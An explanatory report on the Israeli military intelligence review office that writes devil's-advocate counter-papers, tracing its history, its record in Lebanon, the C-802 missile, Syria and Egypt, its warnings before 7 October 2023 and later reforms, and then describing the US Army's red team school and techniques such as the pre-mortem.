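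The office can then check the evidence or question the framework analysts use to interpret it. Yossi Ben Ari, a former senior Aman officer, checked the evidence when he reviewed the origins of the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Aman's leaders believed that Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, had started it deliberately. Ben Ari shut himself in a room for about a month and went through all the intelligence, looking for proof that Arafat had ordered attacks or set the uprising in motion. He found none and concluded that the claim was unjustified. This method is limited by what the service has collected, because the files would not show an order that nobody intercepted. A critic who questioned the framework might instead have asked how Israel's own actions were driving the violence.

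The office produces many dozens of papers a year, but only a handful are formal Ipcha Mistabra papers, or counter-papers. In 2008 Amos Yadlin, then director of Aman, issued a procedure for these. The research division must answer each one in writing, and the director or the head of research must chair a discussion between the two sides. Neither step is required for the office's other papers.

### From the research department to a civilian body

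Sternberg and his co-authors divide the office's history into four periods, according to Kobi Michael's review for INSS. They compare how successful the office was in each period, its relations with the research division and the director, and its place in the organisation.

The archival documents listed in the Maarachot book show some of the turning points. The summary of the first year's work, dated November 1975, is titled "Review in the Research Department", so the reviewers apparently began as part of the department whose work they criticised. On 12 March 1984 the bureau of the director, Ehud Barak, ordered the creation of a separate review department. Barak later used the department's papers as prime minister.

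Document titles from the next few years suggest a quarrel over the department's role. Efraim Kam, an Aman officer, wrote "Review and Research: Rules of the Game" within two months of the order. That October the department issued a warning about an Aman discussion of options for action, and six days later the director's assistant for research responded with a paper called "Proportions". A July 1986 document is headed "Review Note (Superfluous)". In 1987 Kam wrote about the blurring of the boundary between research and review.

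The department may also have strayed from criticising assessments into recommending policy. The archives contain proposals from 1984, probably written by the department, to open contacts with Rifaat Assad, the Syrian president's brother, and to withdraw from Lebanon unilaterally, as Israel did 16 years later. Some later heads also wanted to review operations, intelligence collection and force building, but they struggled to win acceptance and to match the expertise of the people in those fields. Sternberg and his co-authors therefore advise the office to take on such work sparingly, and only when a superior assigns it.

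The office's status last changed under Tamir Hayman, who directed Aman from 2018 to 2021 and decided to make the office a civilian body. In principle this could increase its independence, because a civilian does not need a general's support for the next promotion. The office could also lose some access and standing, since officers may confide less in someone outside their hierarchy. The change was only a few years old when the office wrote its warnings of September 2023.

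### Lebanon: a forecast that came true

The most detailed evidence about the office's influence comes from four cases in the Maarachot book. Officers who served in the office helped tell three of them, and the book warns that each account gives only one side.

In the late 1990s Israeli troops still held a strip of southern Lebanon, where they were fighting Hezbollah, a Shiite movement backed by Iran and Syria. In February 1997 a helicopter crash killed 73 soldiers on their way to bases there, and in September an ambush killed 12 more. Aman nevertheless opposed leaving without Syria's agreement. It expected Hezbollah to follow the army to the border and attack Israel itself, causing more casualties than the occupation did.

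Colonel Shmuel Even, then head of the review department, argued the opposite in a counter-paper on 27 March 1998. He predicted that a unilateral withdrawal would significantly reduce attacks on Israel, at least for the next few years. He reasoned that Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had all wanted Israel out for years, and that large attacks could bring its army back. Hezbollah also depended on the loyalty of southern Lebanon's Shiite population, which expected reconstruction. Syria, he argued, would not risk Israeli retaliation on its own soil and wanted to lose its reputation in Washington as a sponsor of terrorism. Colonel Even believed his own argument, so the paper was authentic dissent, although it took the form of an assigned exercise.

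In May 1999, shortly before an Israeli election, Even issued a second counter-paper with the stronger prediction that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border at all. Aman's leaders discussed his papers at several meetings and rejected them.

Kashi made much the same forecast when he succeeded Even, but for a different reason. He thought Hezbollah did not want Israel to leave, because the occupation justified its weapons and its claim to be Lebanon's defender. His predecessor had described withdrawal as a prize that Hezbollah would protect. Both men expected a quieter border, so the quiet that followed could not show whose reasoning was right.

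When Hezbollah stepped up its attacks in May 2000, Aman thought the group wanted to look as if it were driving Israel out, while Kashi thought it was trying to delay or prevent the withdrawal. The department put Kashi's view to the research division in writing, but no reply is recorded.

The research division had also written its own counter-paper that spring, predicting that Hezbollah would not turn to terrorism after a unilateral withdrawal. The division's leaders discussed it seriously but did not change their assessment. When the director asked Captain Liat Levi, who had written it, for her real opinion, she said she expected a few attacks, not complete calm. The withdrawal was the most disputed question of the time, and analysts had the right to write memos giving dissenting personal opinions. Apart from this paper and some that Kashi had written in earlier posts, no analyst in the division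 published one before the withdrawal.

The department found a better audience in the prime minister's office. Ehud Barak's military secretary and his intelligence aide briefed him on its papers, which gave him arguments to use in his discussions. The papers' effect on his decision to withdraw from Lebanon is doubtful, because he had already told the army's chief of staff that he intended to leave by July 2000 even without a deal with Syria.

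Israel withdrew in May 2000, and attacks along the border fell in the following years. Even's first forecast was therefore good, but his second was overstated. Hezbollah abducted Israeli soldiers in October 2000 at Har Dov, a disputed part of the frontier, and carried out most of its attacks there until 2006, when another abduction led to a war. Yossi Baidatz, who succeeded Kuperwasser as head of research, has called Lebanon the department's greatest and only success.

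### The C-802 missile: a letter without an answer

In April 2003 Kashi was teaching a course for section heads in naval intelligence. To practise reasoning from a hypothesis to the evidence, the class examined whether Hezbollah had weapons designed to attack Israeli ships. The accepted view was that Hezbollah could only fire artillery out to sea and hope to hit something.

Kashi first asked the class whether Iran had anything suitable to give Hezbollah. It did, because it made missiles that can be fired at ships from the shore. Kashi then asked whether Iran would refuse if Hezbollah requested some, which seemed unlikely, since it had already supplied rockets with a range of 250 kilometres. When Kashi asked whether Hezbollah would turn the missiles down, the class laughed. Kashi concluded that either Israel had failed to collect the evidence or its analysts had not understood what they already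 had.

This reasoning proves little by itself, because it applies to almost any weapon that Iran produced, but it helped Kashi decide what to look for. He searched Aman's databases and found several reports of such missiles, some of which pointed to the C-802, a long-range anti-ship missile. The next day he wrote to the navy's intelligence research department and sent copies to the research offices in Aman. Nobody replied. Kashi did not write to the navy again, but he put the matter in a file of unsolved questions and checked it every month. No new evidence appeared in the next three years.

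On the morning of 14 July 2006, two days into the war with Hezbollah, the head of naval intelligence asked his staff whether Hezbollah could threaten the navy's ships. Most said no. One lieutenant colonel said Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles, but he was relying mainly on a gut feeling. That evening a missile hit the *Hanit*, one of Israel's most advanced warships, off Beirut and killed four of its crew.

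The next morning, the director of Aman asked Kashi why nobody had raised the possibility, and Kashi told him about the letter. Naval intelligence had drafted a reply in July 2003 but never sent it. The drafters wrote that they already knew of the reports, and that Iran had no reason to give a sophisticated missile to a non-state terrorist organisation. Kashi could have challenged that assumption if he had seen the reply.

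The navy's investigators did not interview Kashi either. In October 2006 he learned by chance that the chief of staff was about to hear their findings, and asked to attend. The investigators named a lack of intelligence about the missiles as one of the two causes. After Kashi described his letter, the chief of staff had the intelligence part of the investigation redone.

The office had access and independence in this case, since Kashi had seen the raw reports and was free to pursue his own hypothesis. It lacked influence, partly because it dropped the question after one letter. Sternberg and his co-authors accept some of the blame and ask whether the department should have checked what the navy did with its warning. Yadlin's 2008 procedure would not have solved the problem, because it covers only formal counter-papers from the office to the research division, and Kashi had sent a letter to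 the navy.

### The Syrian reactor: dissent from inside the research division

In the third case the critics were analysts, and the review department was among those who got it wrong. By 2005 officers in Aman's technological arena believed that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on something important in the nuclear field. They couldn't prove it, and most nuclear intelligence collection focused, with some reason, on Iran. Syria received few resources because the officers lacked evidence, and this shortage kept them from finding much.

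Intelligence services had recently overestimated Iraq's weapons on circumstantial evidence, but the Israelis had missed a Libyan nuclear programme, so the two cases offered contradictory lessons. The officer in charge of the Syrian question, whom the book calls Major Y., had misjudged both.

In January 2006 he suggested in a paper that Syria might be building a reactor near Deir ez-Zor, in the east of the country. He had developed the idea while away on a course, at some distance from the daily flow of reports. He worried that people would laugh at him, so he called the paper a basis for brainstorming and included the rival theory that Syria had no military nuclear programme. He also put "outside the box" in the title so that readers would treat it as a kind of Ipcha Mistabra paper, which reduced the risk of looking irresponsible if he was wrong.

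The label probably also weakened his argument, judging by Nemeth's experiments. The review department had no part in his discovery, but Aman's familiarity with counter-papers may have made it easier for him to publish.

As a test, he also recommended searching images of the area for suspicious buildings near the river, and in July 2006 Aman's imagery analysts picked out the right one. The ridicule continued anyway. The northern arena, which was responsible for Syria, asked in the title of a presentation whether it had all been a dream. Weeks before the decisive proof arrived, an expert from another body accused Major Y., in front of most of his branch's officers, of hallucinating and misleading the country.

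In one paper, the review department wrote that it thought Syria was secretly doing research that might have nuclear uses, but that this activity was still at an early stage. Syria's construction of a reactor was far advanced, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007. The main text of the Maarachot book dates the paper to November 2006, but a footnote gives November 2007, after the bombing.

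Major Y. had the support of his commander, the head of the nuclear branch, and colleagues who worked on the subject every day. One of them correctly worked out a theory about the reactor's fuel. A small review office that covers the whole region cannot easily match that knowledge. Sternberg and his co-authors concede that the case may support the view that research bodies can do this kind of criticism themselves. But the case they chose is a rare success. The same research division had missed the reactor for years, as had the officers who eventually found it.

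### The Arab uprisings: a counter-paper and a real opinion

In 2010 the research division expected that someone from Egypt's ruling elite would succeed President Hosni Mubarak, who was in poor health, and that the regime would continue. Yadlin asked the review department for a counter-paper. In August the department argued that Egypt's security establishment did not want the presidency to pass by inheritance. It wrote that public anger was building and would probably break out when Mubarak died or was close to death, and that the generals could then use the protests to take power.

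The department asked the research division for a response, but the division neither answered in writing nor held the discussion that Yadlin's procedure required. One arena head invited the department to present the paper to his analysts on 17 January 2011. When the analysts asked what the presenters really believed, the presenters agreed with the arena that an orderly succession was likely, but said that mass protest was more likely to destabilise Egypt than the arena had estimated.

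Mass protests began in Egypt eight days later, and Mubarak fell in February. The counter-paper was right about the hidden anger and the army's interests but wrong about what would set off the protests. The answer the presenters gave in January is arguably more useful to a decision maker than the paper, because it indicates how much the official estimate should change. Neither the department nor the research division had warned of upheaval across the region.

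When the unrest reached Syria in March 2011, the department expected President Bashar Assad to survive, and it kept to that view. It reasoned that the United States would not act to remove him and that Syrians feared a war between their communities. The research division, by contrast, gave him little chance in June and thought a Sunni-dominated government would probably replace his in the medium or long term. A year later the division listed five scenarios without giving any of them a probability.

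In 2023, Sternberg and his co-authors counted the department's forecast that Assad would survive as correct, though not necessarily for the right reasons, since Russia and Iran had intervened to save him. Rebels led by Sunni Islamists overthrew him in December 2024. The department had been right for more than thirteen years, but on a generous reading, the research division's long-term forecast has now come true too. Both forecasts are hard to score because neither "survive" nor "long term" had a date attached.

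### How to judge the office

The office chooses its subjects and builds on the research division's work, so it could be right on those subjects and still be unable to do the division's job. The Maarachot book is therefore too quick to argue against judging the office by its accuracy. It reasons that if a handful of critics forecast better than the division, Aman should replace the division with them. Aman could record and compare how often the official view proved wrong when the office dissented and when it did not. Four selected stories don't allow this comparison, because they leave out the false alarms and the reactor case was chosen for its value as an example.

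The book prefers to judge the office by the competition it creates, and the cases it describes show a mixed record by that standard. In the Lebanon debate, Aman's leaders held several meetings on Even's papers, and the research division later wrote a counter-paper. But the navy never sent its answer about the missile, and the research division gave no formal answer on Egypt. The office needed responses from the other side to create competition, and it could not reliably get them. The book concludes that the office had little ability to change assessments or army policy. Kashi remarked that it was far better at analysing than at persuading.

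The book also finds that the office works best when the director trusts its head, but the cases fit this only loosely. Yadlin made counter-papers binding on the research division and commissioned the one on Egypt himself, yet the division ignored his procedure. In the Lebanon debate the director rejected the office's view, but the office still reached the prime minister. A director's trust probably helps, but the office also needs a rule that someone enforces and a way to reach readers above the director. The book's authors also had ties to the organisation they were judging. Sternberg once headed the office, and a former and a serving director of Aman endorsed the book.

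Sternberg and his co-authors report that many people, including heads of intelligence research bodies, doubt the office's value. The doubters have an interest in the matter, since the office exists to criticise their work, but they also see the papers that led nowhere, which outsiders do not. Baidatz's remark about a single success is hard to answer with the book's evidence, because in the missile case the office was right but changed nothing. The best reply is that the office costs very little, so a few improvements over five decades could justify it.

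### Attempts in the Mossad and the Shin Bet

Other Israeli agencies tried the model with less success. The Shin Bet, the domestic security service, set up a review department in its research unit, and Matza, one of the book's three authors, headed it for a time. The Mossad made limited attempts. According to Michael's book review for INSS, the book concludes that the model failed in both services, as did several efforts to create a joint office for the whole intelligence community.

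Aman's history suggests some reasons. Aman set up its office after a disaster, and the office had a large research division to criticise and one director who could protect it. A joint office would need raw intelligence from several agencies, whose chiefs would have little reason to help a critic they did not control. A law establishing a national body could require the agencies to share their material and answer its papers, but Yadlin's experience with the Egypt paper suggests that someone would also have to enforce it.

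## What the inquiries into 7 October 2023 show about the Israeli office

On 7 October 2023 about 5,000 attackers from Gaza broke through Israel's border defences and killed more than 1,160 people, by the Israeli army's count. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, led the attack. Aman had believed for years that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas wanted quiet. The head of the review department had argued against that belief in late September.

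### Four warnings in seven days

The account of those warnings comes from a letter that the head of the department, whose name is not public, wrote on 3 December 2023, eight weeks after the attack. Israel's Channel 12 television quoted the letter in January 2024, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarised the broadcast. He listed four occasions:

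- On 21 September he sent a written note to decision-makers throughout the army and the government.
- On 26 September he sent them a second note.
- The same day he made the argument in a talk at Aman's annual strategic assessment session.
- On 27 September he repeated it at a weekly discussion before the director of Aman.

He predicted that Hamas "would soon launch a confrontation with Israel" and gave two main reasons. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal diplomatic relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

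In the passages quoted, he gave no date beyond "soon" and did not describe the attack, so an exchange of rockets would have fulfilled the prediction as well as an invasion did. A footnote in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study from an American defence research institute, cites the headline of Channel 12's own article, in which he imagines "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". That is closer to what happened, but on a far smaller scale.

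The events support his conclusion better than they support his reasons. Army investigators found that Hamas had been preparing for war since 2016. Zitun reported in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that Hamas had meant to invade in the autumn of 2022 and again at Passover 2023, but postponed the attack to get its elite force ready. Saudi diplomacy in September 2023 cannot explain a decision that old, though it may have affected the timing.

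The letter is imperfect evidence because its author had an interest in showing that he had given warning, and he may have remembered his notes as sharper than they were. But he named dates, meetings and many recipients, any of whom could have contradicted him.

Two well-informed writers nevertheless seem not to count these warnings. Kuperwasser, the former research head, wrote in *הסערה המושלמת* ("The Perfect Storm", 2025) that it is not known whether the department disagreed with the researchers about Hamas's intentions, and that if it did, it influenced nobody. Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 failure, wrote in a 2025 chapter for Maarachot that, as far as is known, only low-ranking individuals challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. Both men wrote more than a year after the broadcast, but they may have missed or doubted the letter, or they may not regard a devil's advocate's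 paper as real disagreement. Kuperwasser says that the department lost influence over the years mainly because readers realised that its contrary assessments did not necessarily express its own opinion. Publishing the two notes would show what their author predicted, but not how seriously anyone took it.

### Warnings from outside the office

A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit, had more concrete evidence. Known publicly only as V., she analysed Hamas's training exercises and concluded that its forces were practising "Jericho Wall", the Israeli name for a Hamas plan to defeat the army's Gaza Division and capture towns in southern Israel. Israeli intelligence had obtained one version of the plan in 2018 and another in 2022. Shortly before the attack, according to Hanauer and Connell, V. emailed the division's intelligence officer and other senior intelligence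 officers to say that the plan no longer existed only on paper. She compared her message to the ram's horn that warns a city in the Book of Ezekiel.

A senior officer had described the scenario of one exercise as "completely imaginary". Press reports attribute the remark to Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the division's intelligence officer, who has given his own version in court. Ganot (2026) reports from the files, in *'Targeted killing'*, that Amidror says he ordered the analysis himself and that the exchange took place before V.'s full findings went out. He also says he wrote that there was "quite a lot of gold here to mine". Both accounts could be true, since an officer can find an enemy's training interesting and still not expect an attack. Amidror's defence is harder to reconcile with the response to his own division's raids section, which appears in the table.

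| Who gave the warning | Content | Who received it | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the review department | Hamas has new reasons to start a confrontation soon | Decision-makers in the army and government, and the director of Aman in person | No known change | The Times of Israel |
| V., Unit 8200 | Hamas has practised its invasion plan and can carry it out | The Gaza Division's intelligence officer and other intelligence officers | Further analysis, by Amidror's account, but no alert | Hanauer and Connell; Ganot |
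| Head of the Gaza Division's raids section, about two months before the attack | Hamas's exercises resemble Jericho Wall | The division's intelligence officer | He called the scenario "not serious" and did not present it when the chief of staff visited | Maarachot |
| Soldiers watching the border | Men with maps are examining the fence, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly | Their superiors | Superiors ignored the reports, and one threatened a soldier with court-martial | Hanauer and Connell |

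The department's argument thus reached the top of the army and government, while the evidence from the field mostly stopped at the Gaza Division. The two would have been stronger together, because a leader could dismiss the department head's argument about Hamas's motives as speculation and V.'s argument about its abilities as mere training.

The department's mandate made it harder to combine them. On 7 October it was authorized to review only the research division's assessments, according to All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*, citing Army Radio. V. worked in a different part of Aman, and the officer she was trying to convince served in a field division.

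V. could also have written a "different opinion" memo, which Unit 8200 called the "personal duty to warn". Kuperwasser argues that such a memo would have brought her findings to senior officers and obliged them to respond, and says that nobody issued one before the attack. Analysts had long been reluctant to use the memo, and a junior soldier might also have feared punishment, given the threat of a court-martial.

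### What investigators have said about dissent

Israel still has no state commission of inquiry like the one that followed the 1973 war, so most of the official evidence comes from the army's investigations of itself. On the third anniversary of the attack, Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reported that critics feared the delay would lead to lost evidence and confused testimony.

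The army released its main inquiries in February 2025. The investigators wrote that "there was no systematic effort to challenge" the belief that Hamas did not want a war. Bar-Joseph quotes a summary in which the army blames a lack of criticism, doubt and argument in the culture of intelligence research. Neither finding contradicts the head of the review department, because four presentations in a week hardly amount to a systematic effort. But the department's job was to make such a challenge, and the investigators evidently did not think its work amounted to one.

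The investigators also wrote that nobody had detected any sign of the event in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". V.'s emails contradict this, unless the investigators meant signs of an attack on that morning. Yehoshua reports in *October 7 was not an accident* that Yossi Sariel, the outgoing commander of Unit 8200, also complained that the investigation had overlooked key questions about root causes.

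A committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. It concluded in November 2025 that the available intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to Lappin's *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’*. Lappin lists failings by the general staff, Aman and the other large commands, but none by the review department.

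Turgeman's team also found that nobody had investigated how the army handled Jericho Wall. Fabian reports in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel on Hamas attack* that the chief of staff gave another retired general, Roni Numa, two months to do so. Numa was still investigating in July 2026, when he first spoke publicly about the work, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). His findings could bear directly on the review department, which could not use a plan it had never seen. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff at the time of the attack, learned of the plan two weeks into the war, and Kuperwasser writes that the head of the research division did not know of it either.

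In a January 2025 letter, the State Comptroller accused the army of disrupting his audits by routing all contact with his staff through a special administration. In May his legal adviser wrote to the military's defence lawyers that the Comptroller had a duty to audit politicians as well as soldiers on the core issues. The letters concern his right to investigate and contain no evidence about how the army treated dissent.

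Studies by outsiders and former officers describe the department itself in more detail. Hanauer and Connell write that by 2023 it had one civilian and a small number of reservists, while Army Radio counted two officers. By either count, only a handful of people were checking assessments about Iran, Lebanon, Syria and the Palestinians.

The review department was one of four safeguards that Aman adopted after 1973, and Kuperwasser argues that all four had weakened. To the best of his knowledge, Aman had long since stopped using a list of enemy actions meant to trigger a warning automatically, and had stopped holding a daily discussion of warnings. At least five bodies shared responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, but they relied on similar information and methods and made the same mistake. Because the safeguards failed together, it is difficult to tell how much difference a stronger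 review department would have made.

### Changes since the attack

Early in 2025, as the army prepared to publish its inquiries, Army Radio reported that Aman was enlarging the department considerably. The department would gain the authority to review every unit in Aman, which would let it examine work like V.'s. Its head would become a brigadier general, the rank held in 2023 by the head of the research division, whose work the department criticises most.

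If the new head is a serving officer, the higher rank gives him more standing, but he loses some of the protection that came with Hayman's change to a civilian body. The reported changes do not include a duty to answer the department's papers, although earlier cases suggest that the lack of such a duty was the department's greatest weakness.

Kuperwasser confirmed in 2025 that Aman and the Shin Bet had begun to strengthen internal review. Dozens of intelligence reservists had a lower opinion of the army's progress. Ynetnews' undated report *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* describes their letter to the State Comptroller. In it, they accused the army of repeatedly silencing alternative views and failing to set up a structured system for hearing dissent, and they asked for a critical oversight body. The review department was already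 supposed to be such a body, so the request suggests that the department meant little to people who worked in the same service.

Most other reforms aim at better information. Aman planned to teach far more Arabic and to revive the unit for monitoring public sources that it had closed in 2021. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* that the army had doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion by July 2026. These changes may give a future critic better evidence, but they don't require anyone to listen to that critic.

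Kuperwasser thinks analysts should first be made to state their doubts and attach probabilities to them. In his example, analysts on the night before the attack see a 30% chance that Hamas is planning a limited ground operation, and a 30% chance that any such operation would come immediately. The chance of an immediate raid is then 9%, which is high enough to justify many precautions. He chose these figures after the event, so they aren't evidence of what an honest analyst would have written that night, but they illustrate how an analyst could have thought an attack unlikely and still have had good reason to wake the commanders.

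He also recommends using artificial intelligence to search old reports and find contradictions between new information and the accepted view. Such a search would probably have brought Jericho Wall to the attention of people who had never heard of it, but it would not have changed the minds of those who knew the plan and dismissed it. Numa has warned against replacing expertise with technology. He was shocked to learn that some people in the intelligence units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture.

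The army has also punished and rewarded individuals. It removed the former director of Aman from reserve duty in November 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. Swan (2026), in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*, reported Amidror's dismissal the following September, and weeks later the chief of staff gave V. a certificate for "intellectual courage and professionalism". Amidror argues that the army singled him out for a failure that many others shared. His case may lead officers to listen more carefully to sergeants, or to protect themselves by passing every warning upwards, which would leave their superiors with more false alarms to sort through.

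### Three explanations for the department's failure

One explanation is that the department had access to leaders but no influence over them. Its notes went to the right people, and its head spoke in front of the director of Aman, yet the official assessment stayed the same.

An episode that Kuperwasser describes supports this explanation. About two weeks before the attack, Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, asked Aman to re-examine its assessment of Hamas. Aman gave the task to the head of the research division's Palestinian section, which had written the assessment, and the section head saw no reason to change it. Aman could have sought a second opinion from the review department, which was circulating its first note at about the same time. The story needs checking, because Kuperwasser's footnote cites the Maarachot book on the department, which he dates to 2022,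 the year before the attack.

The department may have had some influence that nobody noticed. Amit Saar, who led the research division, says he drafted an urgent warning that Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas all considered the time right to attack Israel. He planned to send it to the prime minister after the holiday that fell on 7 October. Aman had sent four warning letters about Israel's enemies earlier that year, and according to Kuperwasser none of them named Gaza as a possible source of attack. Saar may have added Hamas because of the department's notes or for other reasons. Dated drafts of his letter, the minutes of the September meetings and any written replies to the notes would help to show which.

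A second explanation is that the department was too small to matter. Two or three people could not follow Hamas closely while also covering the rest of the region. But Kashi had found the overlooked reports of Hezbollah's anti-ship missile on his own, so the right to see material may matter more than the number of staff. Computer records could show whether the department was able to open V.'s analysis and the Jericho Wall plan. If it was able to but never got round to it, it needed more people. If it had no access, it needed a wider mandate. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any amount of resources would have helped, because the leaders were unwilling to change their minds.

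That doubt leads to the third and most pessimistic explanation, that no such office can overturn a belief that commanders and politicians share. Bar-Joseph contrasts 2023 with 1973 in *50 years and one day* (in Milshtein, 2026). In 1973 many people in Aman warned of war and the director ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong, so a lone critic had few allies among the analysts. Kuperwasser, who also has an interest in having been right, reports a similar experience as an outsider. When he argued in June 2023 that Israel should demilitarise Gaza, decision-makers told him that every professional believed Hamas was deterred.

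Writers disagree about where the shared belief came from. Jones and Geist Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, argue that the agencies deferred to the assumptions and priorities of the prime minister's office. Kuperwasser replies that Aman was willing to contradict the prime minister, as its four letters show, but he concedes that years of joint discussions may have influenced its analysts without their noticing. The disagreement matters for reform because an office inside Aman can question Aman's analysts but has little power over a prime minister.

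The pessimistic explanation goes too far, because some leaders did ask for a second look. Finkelman did so in September, if Kuperwasser is right. Halevi did so in the early hours of 7 October, after dozens of Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards that the Shin Bet had planted to warn of a ground attack. He told Aman to review its information and to question the belief that Hamas wanted to avoid war. The attack began about three hours later. Because leaders shared that belief, they seem to have needed more evidence before they would doubt it. A critic with better evidence and an earlier hearing could reduce this problem. Based on what is public so far, the office's lack of influence best explains the failure, and its narrow mandate made the failure worse.

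Hindsight could distort all of this. The September 2023 notes stand out because the attack followed, but the department writes dozens of papers a year, and leaders were also receiving warnings about Iran, Lebanon and the West Bank. A fair test would cover everything the department wrote about Hamas in 2022 and 2023. If the department had predicted a confrontation every few months, the September notes deserve little credit.

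It is also uncertain what leaders would have done if they had believed the notes. Southern Command's worst case was a raid by about 70 attackers at two points, so the army might have prepared for a raid of that size and still faced 5,000 attackers. But even a vague warning would have justified some modest precautions. Only three of the six observation balloons along the Gaza border were working that morning, and Unit 8200 had stopped listening to the handheld radios that Hamas used in training and then in the attack. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond said that with one hour's notice he could have closed the roads and had all his fighters outside and equipped.

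## The US Army's red team school and the command red teams

The US Army opened a school to train officers as critics and sent them to work on commanders' staffs, whereas Israel put a few critics into one intelligence headquarters.

### Why the Army founded the school

American troops took Baghdad within weeks in 2003 and then spent years fighting an insurgency that their planners had not expected. According to Gerber, the planners' errors included overestimating the Iraqi security forces, failing to foresee that purging Saddam Hussein's Baath party could feed an insurgency, and underestimating the violence between religious communities. Oren recalls that Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the Army's V Corps in the invasion, said the enemy was not exactly the one the corps had war-gamed against.

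The Army responded by founding the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Bryce Hoffman, a graduate who now sells red team training, writes in Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020) that the school originated with a Pentagon team studying the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. The team concluded that the military had failed to challenge its own assumptions, ignored contrary evidence and become arrogant through past success. The school's own brochure, *Red Teaming*, traces it to a task force on intelligence appointed by the Army's chief of staff. Hoffman also says that the school's odd name was meant to hide its purpose from America's adversaries, although the brochure's title reveals that purpose.

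Sources disagree on whether the school was founded in 2004 or 2006. Gerber, Oren, Hoffman and Coffee or Die Magazine, a military news outlet, all give 2004. The U.S. Army's official *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) gives 2006. As head of the Army's training command (TRADOC) from October 2005 to December 2008, Wallace wrote in an undated TRADOC booklet that the command had created the school "2 years ago", which fits either date. Oren's notes cite a September 2005 article about creating a red team capability for the Army, so the work had begun before 2006. The Army most likely established the school in 2004 and began teaching the full course in 2006.

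### What the students learned

The table shows the courses that UFMCS offered in 2012. Graduates of the three longer ones received a code in their personnel records, which let the Army reserve certain posts for trained people.

| Course | Length | How often | Usual students | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team leader | 18 weeks | Twice a year | Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels | 7G |
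| Stop-gap red team leader | 9 weeks | Every quarter | The same ranks, with priority for units about to deploy | 7G |
| Red team member | 6 weeks | Every quarter | Captains and above, senior warrant officers and sergeants, civilian officials, contractors | 7J |
| Critical thinking for practitioners | 2 weeks | Twice a year | Anyone, especially soldiers from units without a red team | None |

On the 18-week course, students read non-Western theory, studied world cultures and religions, researched historical cases and talked to commands in the field. They spent one week on a real problem. Commanders could also send captains, sergeants, civilians or contractors as exceptions.

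By 2015 the leader course had shrunk to about three months. Hoffman, the first civilian from outside government to take it, attended that year with eleven Army officers and one Air Force intelligence officer. Most of the Army officers were majors who had been to Iraq and Afghanistan several times. Their instructor, the retired colonel Kevin Benson, had planned the invasion of Iraq. The reading ranged from Clausewitz to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein.

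Students needed their command's approval to attend, according to UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook*. A commander who disliked criticism could therefore avoid it by not sending anyone.

UFMCS built its teaching on the idea that people fail in predictable ways. They take shortcuts under pressure, assume that a new situation resembles an old one, and make many small decisions that are each close enough but add up to a failure. The curriculum had four strands:

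- **Applied critical thinking** taught students to take an argument apart and examine the evidence and assumptions beneath it.
- **Groupthink mitigation** covered ways of getting honest opinions out of a group before its senior member, or its first speaker, settles the matter.
- **Fostering cultural empathy** meant learning to see a situation as an adversary, an ally or a local population might see it. The Army's 2014 statement described the school's mandate as helping students "escape the influence of Western military thought".
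- **Self-awareness and reflection** had students examine how their own temperament and experience shaped their judgement.

The first two strands are useful for criticizing plans. Cultural empathy is equally useful for playing the enemy, and this overlap may help explain why many commands later kept their adversary cells but not the teams that criticized plans.

### Two of the techniques

Hoffman's class practised the pre-mortem, which Klein developed. It exploits the fact that people find it easier to explain a failure that has happened than to predict one, and it makes finding fault the task, so that a junior officer can do it without seeming disloyal. A typical session goes like this:

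1. The planners explain the plan to everyone in the room.
2. The leader asks them to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed badly. The failure is not open to debate.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason for the failure that comes to mind.
4. The leader goes round the room taking one reason from each person, and continues until the lists are empty. The most senior person speaks last.
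5. The group picks the most serious reasons and changes the plan to deal with them, or records why it has not.
6. The staff keeps the list and rereads it as the operation proceeds.

The silent writing in the third step matters most, because it collects opinions before anyone can influence anyone else.

Another technique, "four ways of seeing", compares how two sides view themselves and each other. In an invented example, foreign instructors are training a partner country's army and plan to leave in two years. The red team might give the four answers as follows.

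| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How do we see ourselves? | As instructors who will go home when the job is done |
| How do they see themselves? | As men from rival provinces, loyal first to their own commanders |
| How do we see them? | As a national army that will fight for its government |
| How do they see us? | As the source of their pay, fuel and air support |

The team then looks for answers that clash. Here the instructors count on an army that will fight without them, while the soldiers fight because the instructors are there. The team now needs evidence for the assumption that the army will hold after the instructors leave. The method is weak because the same few officers usually fill in all four boxes, so "how they see us" may only be another version of "how we see them". Someone who knows the other side well has to check the answers.

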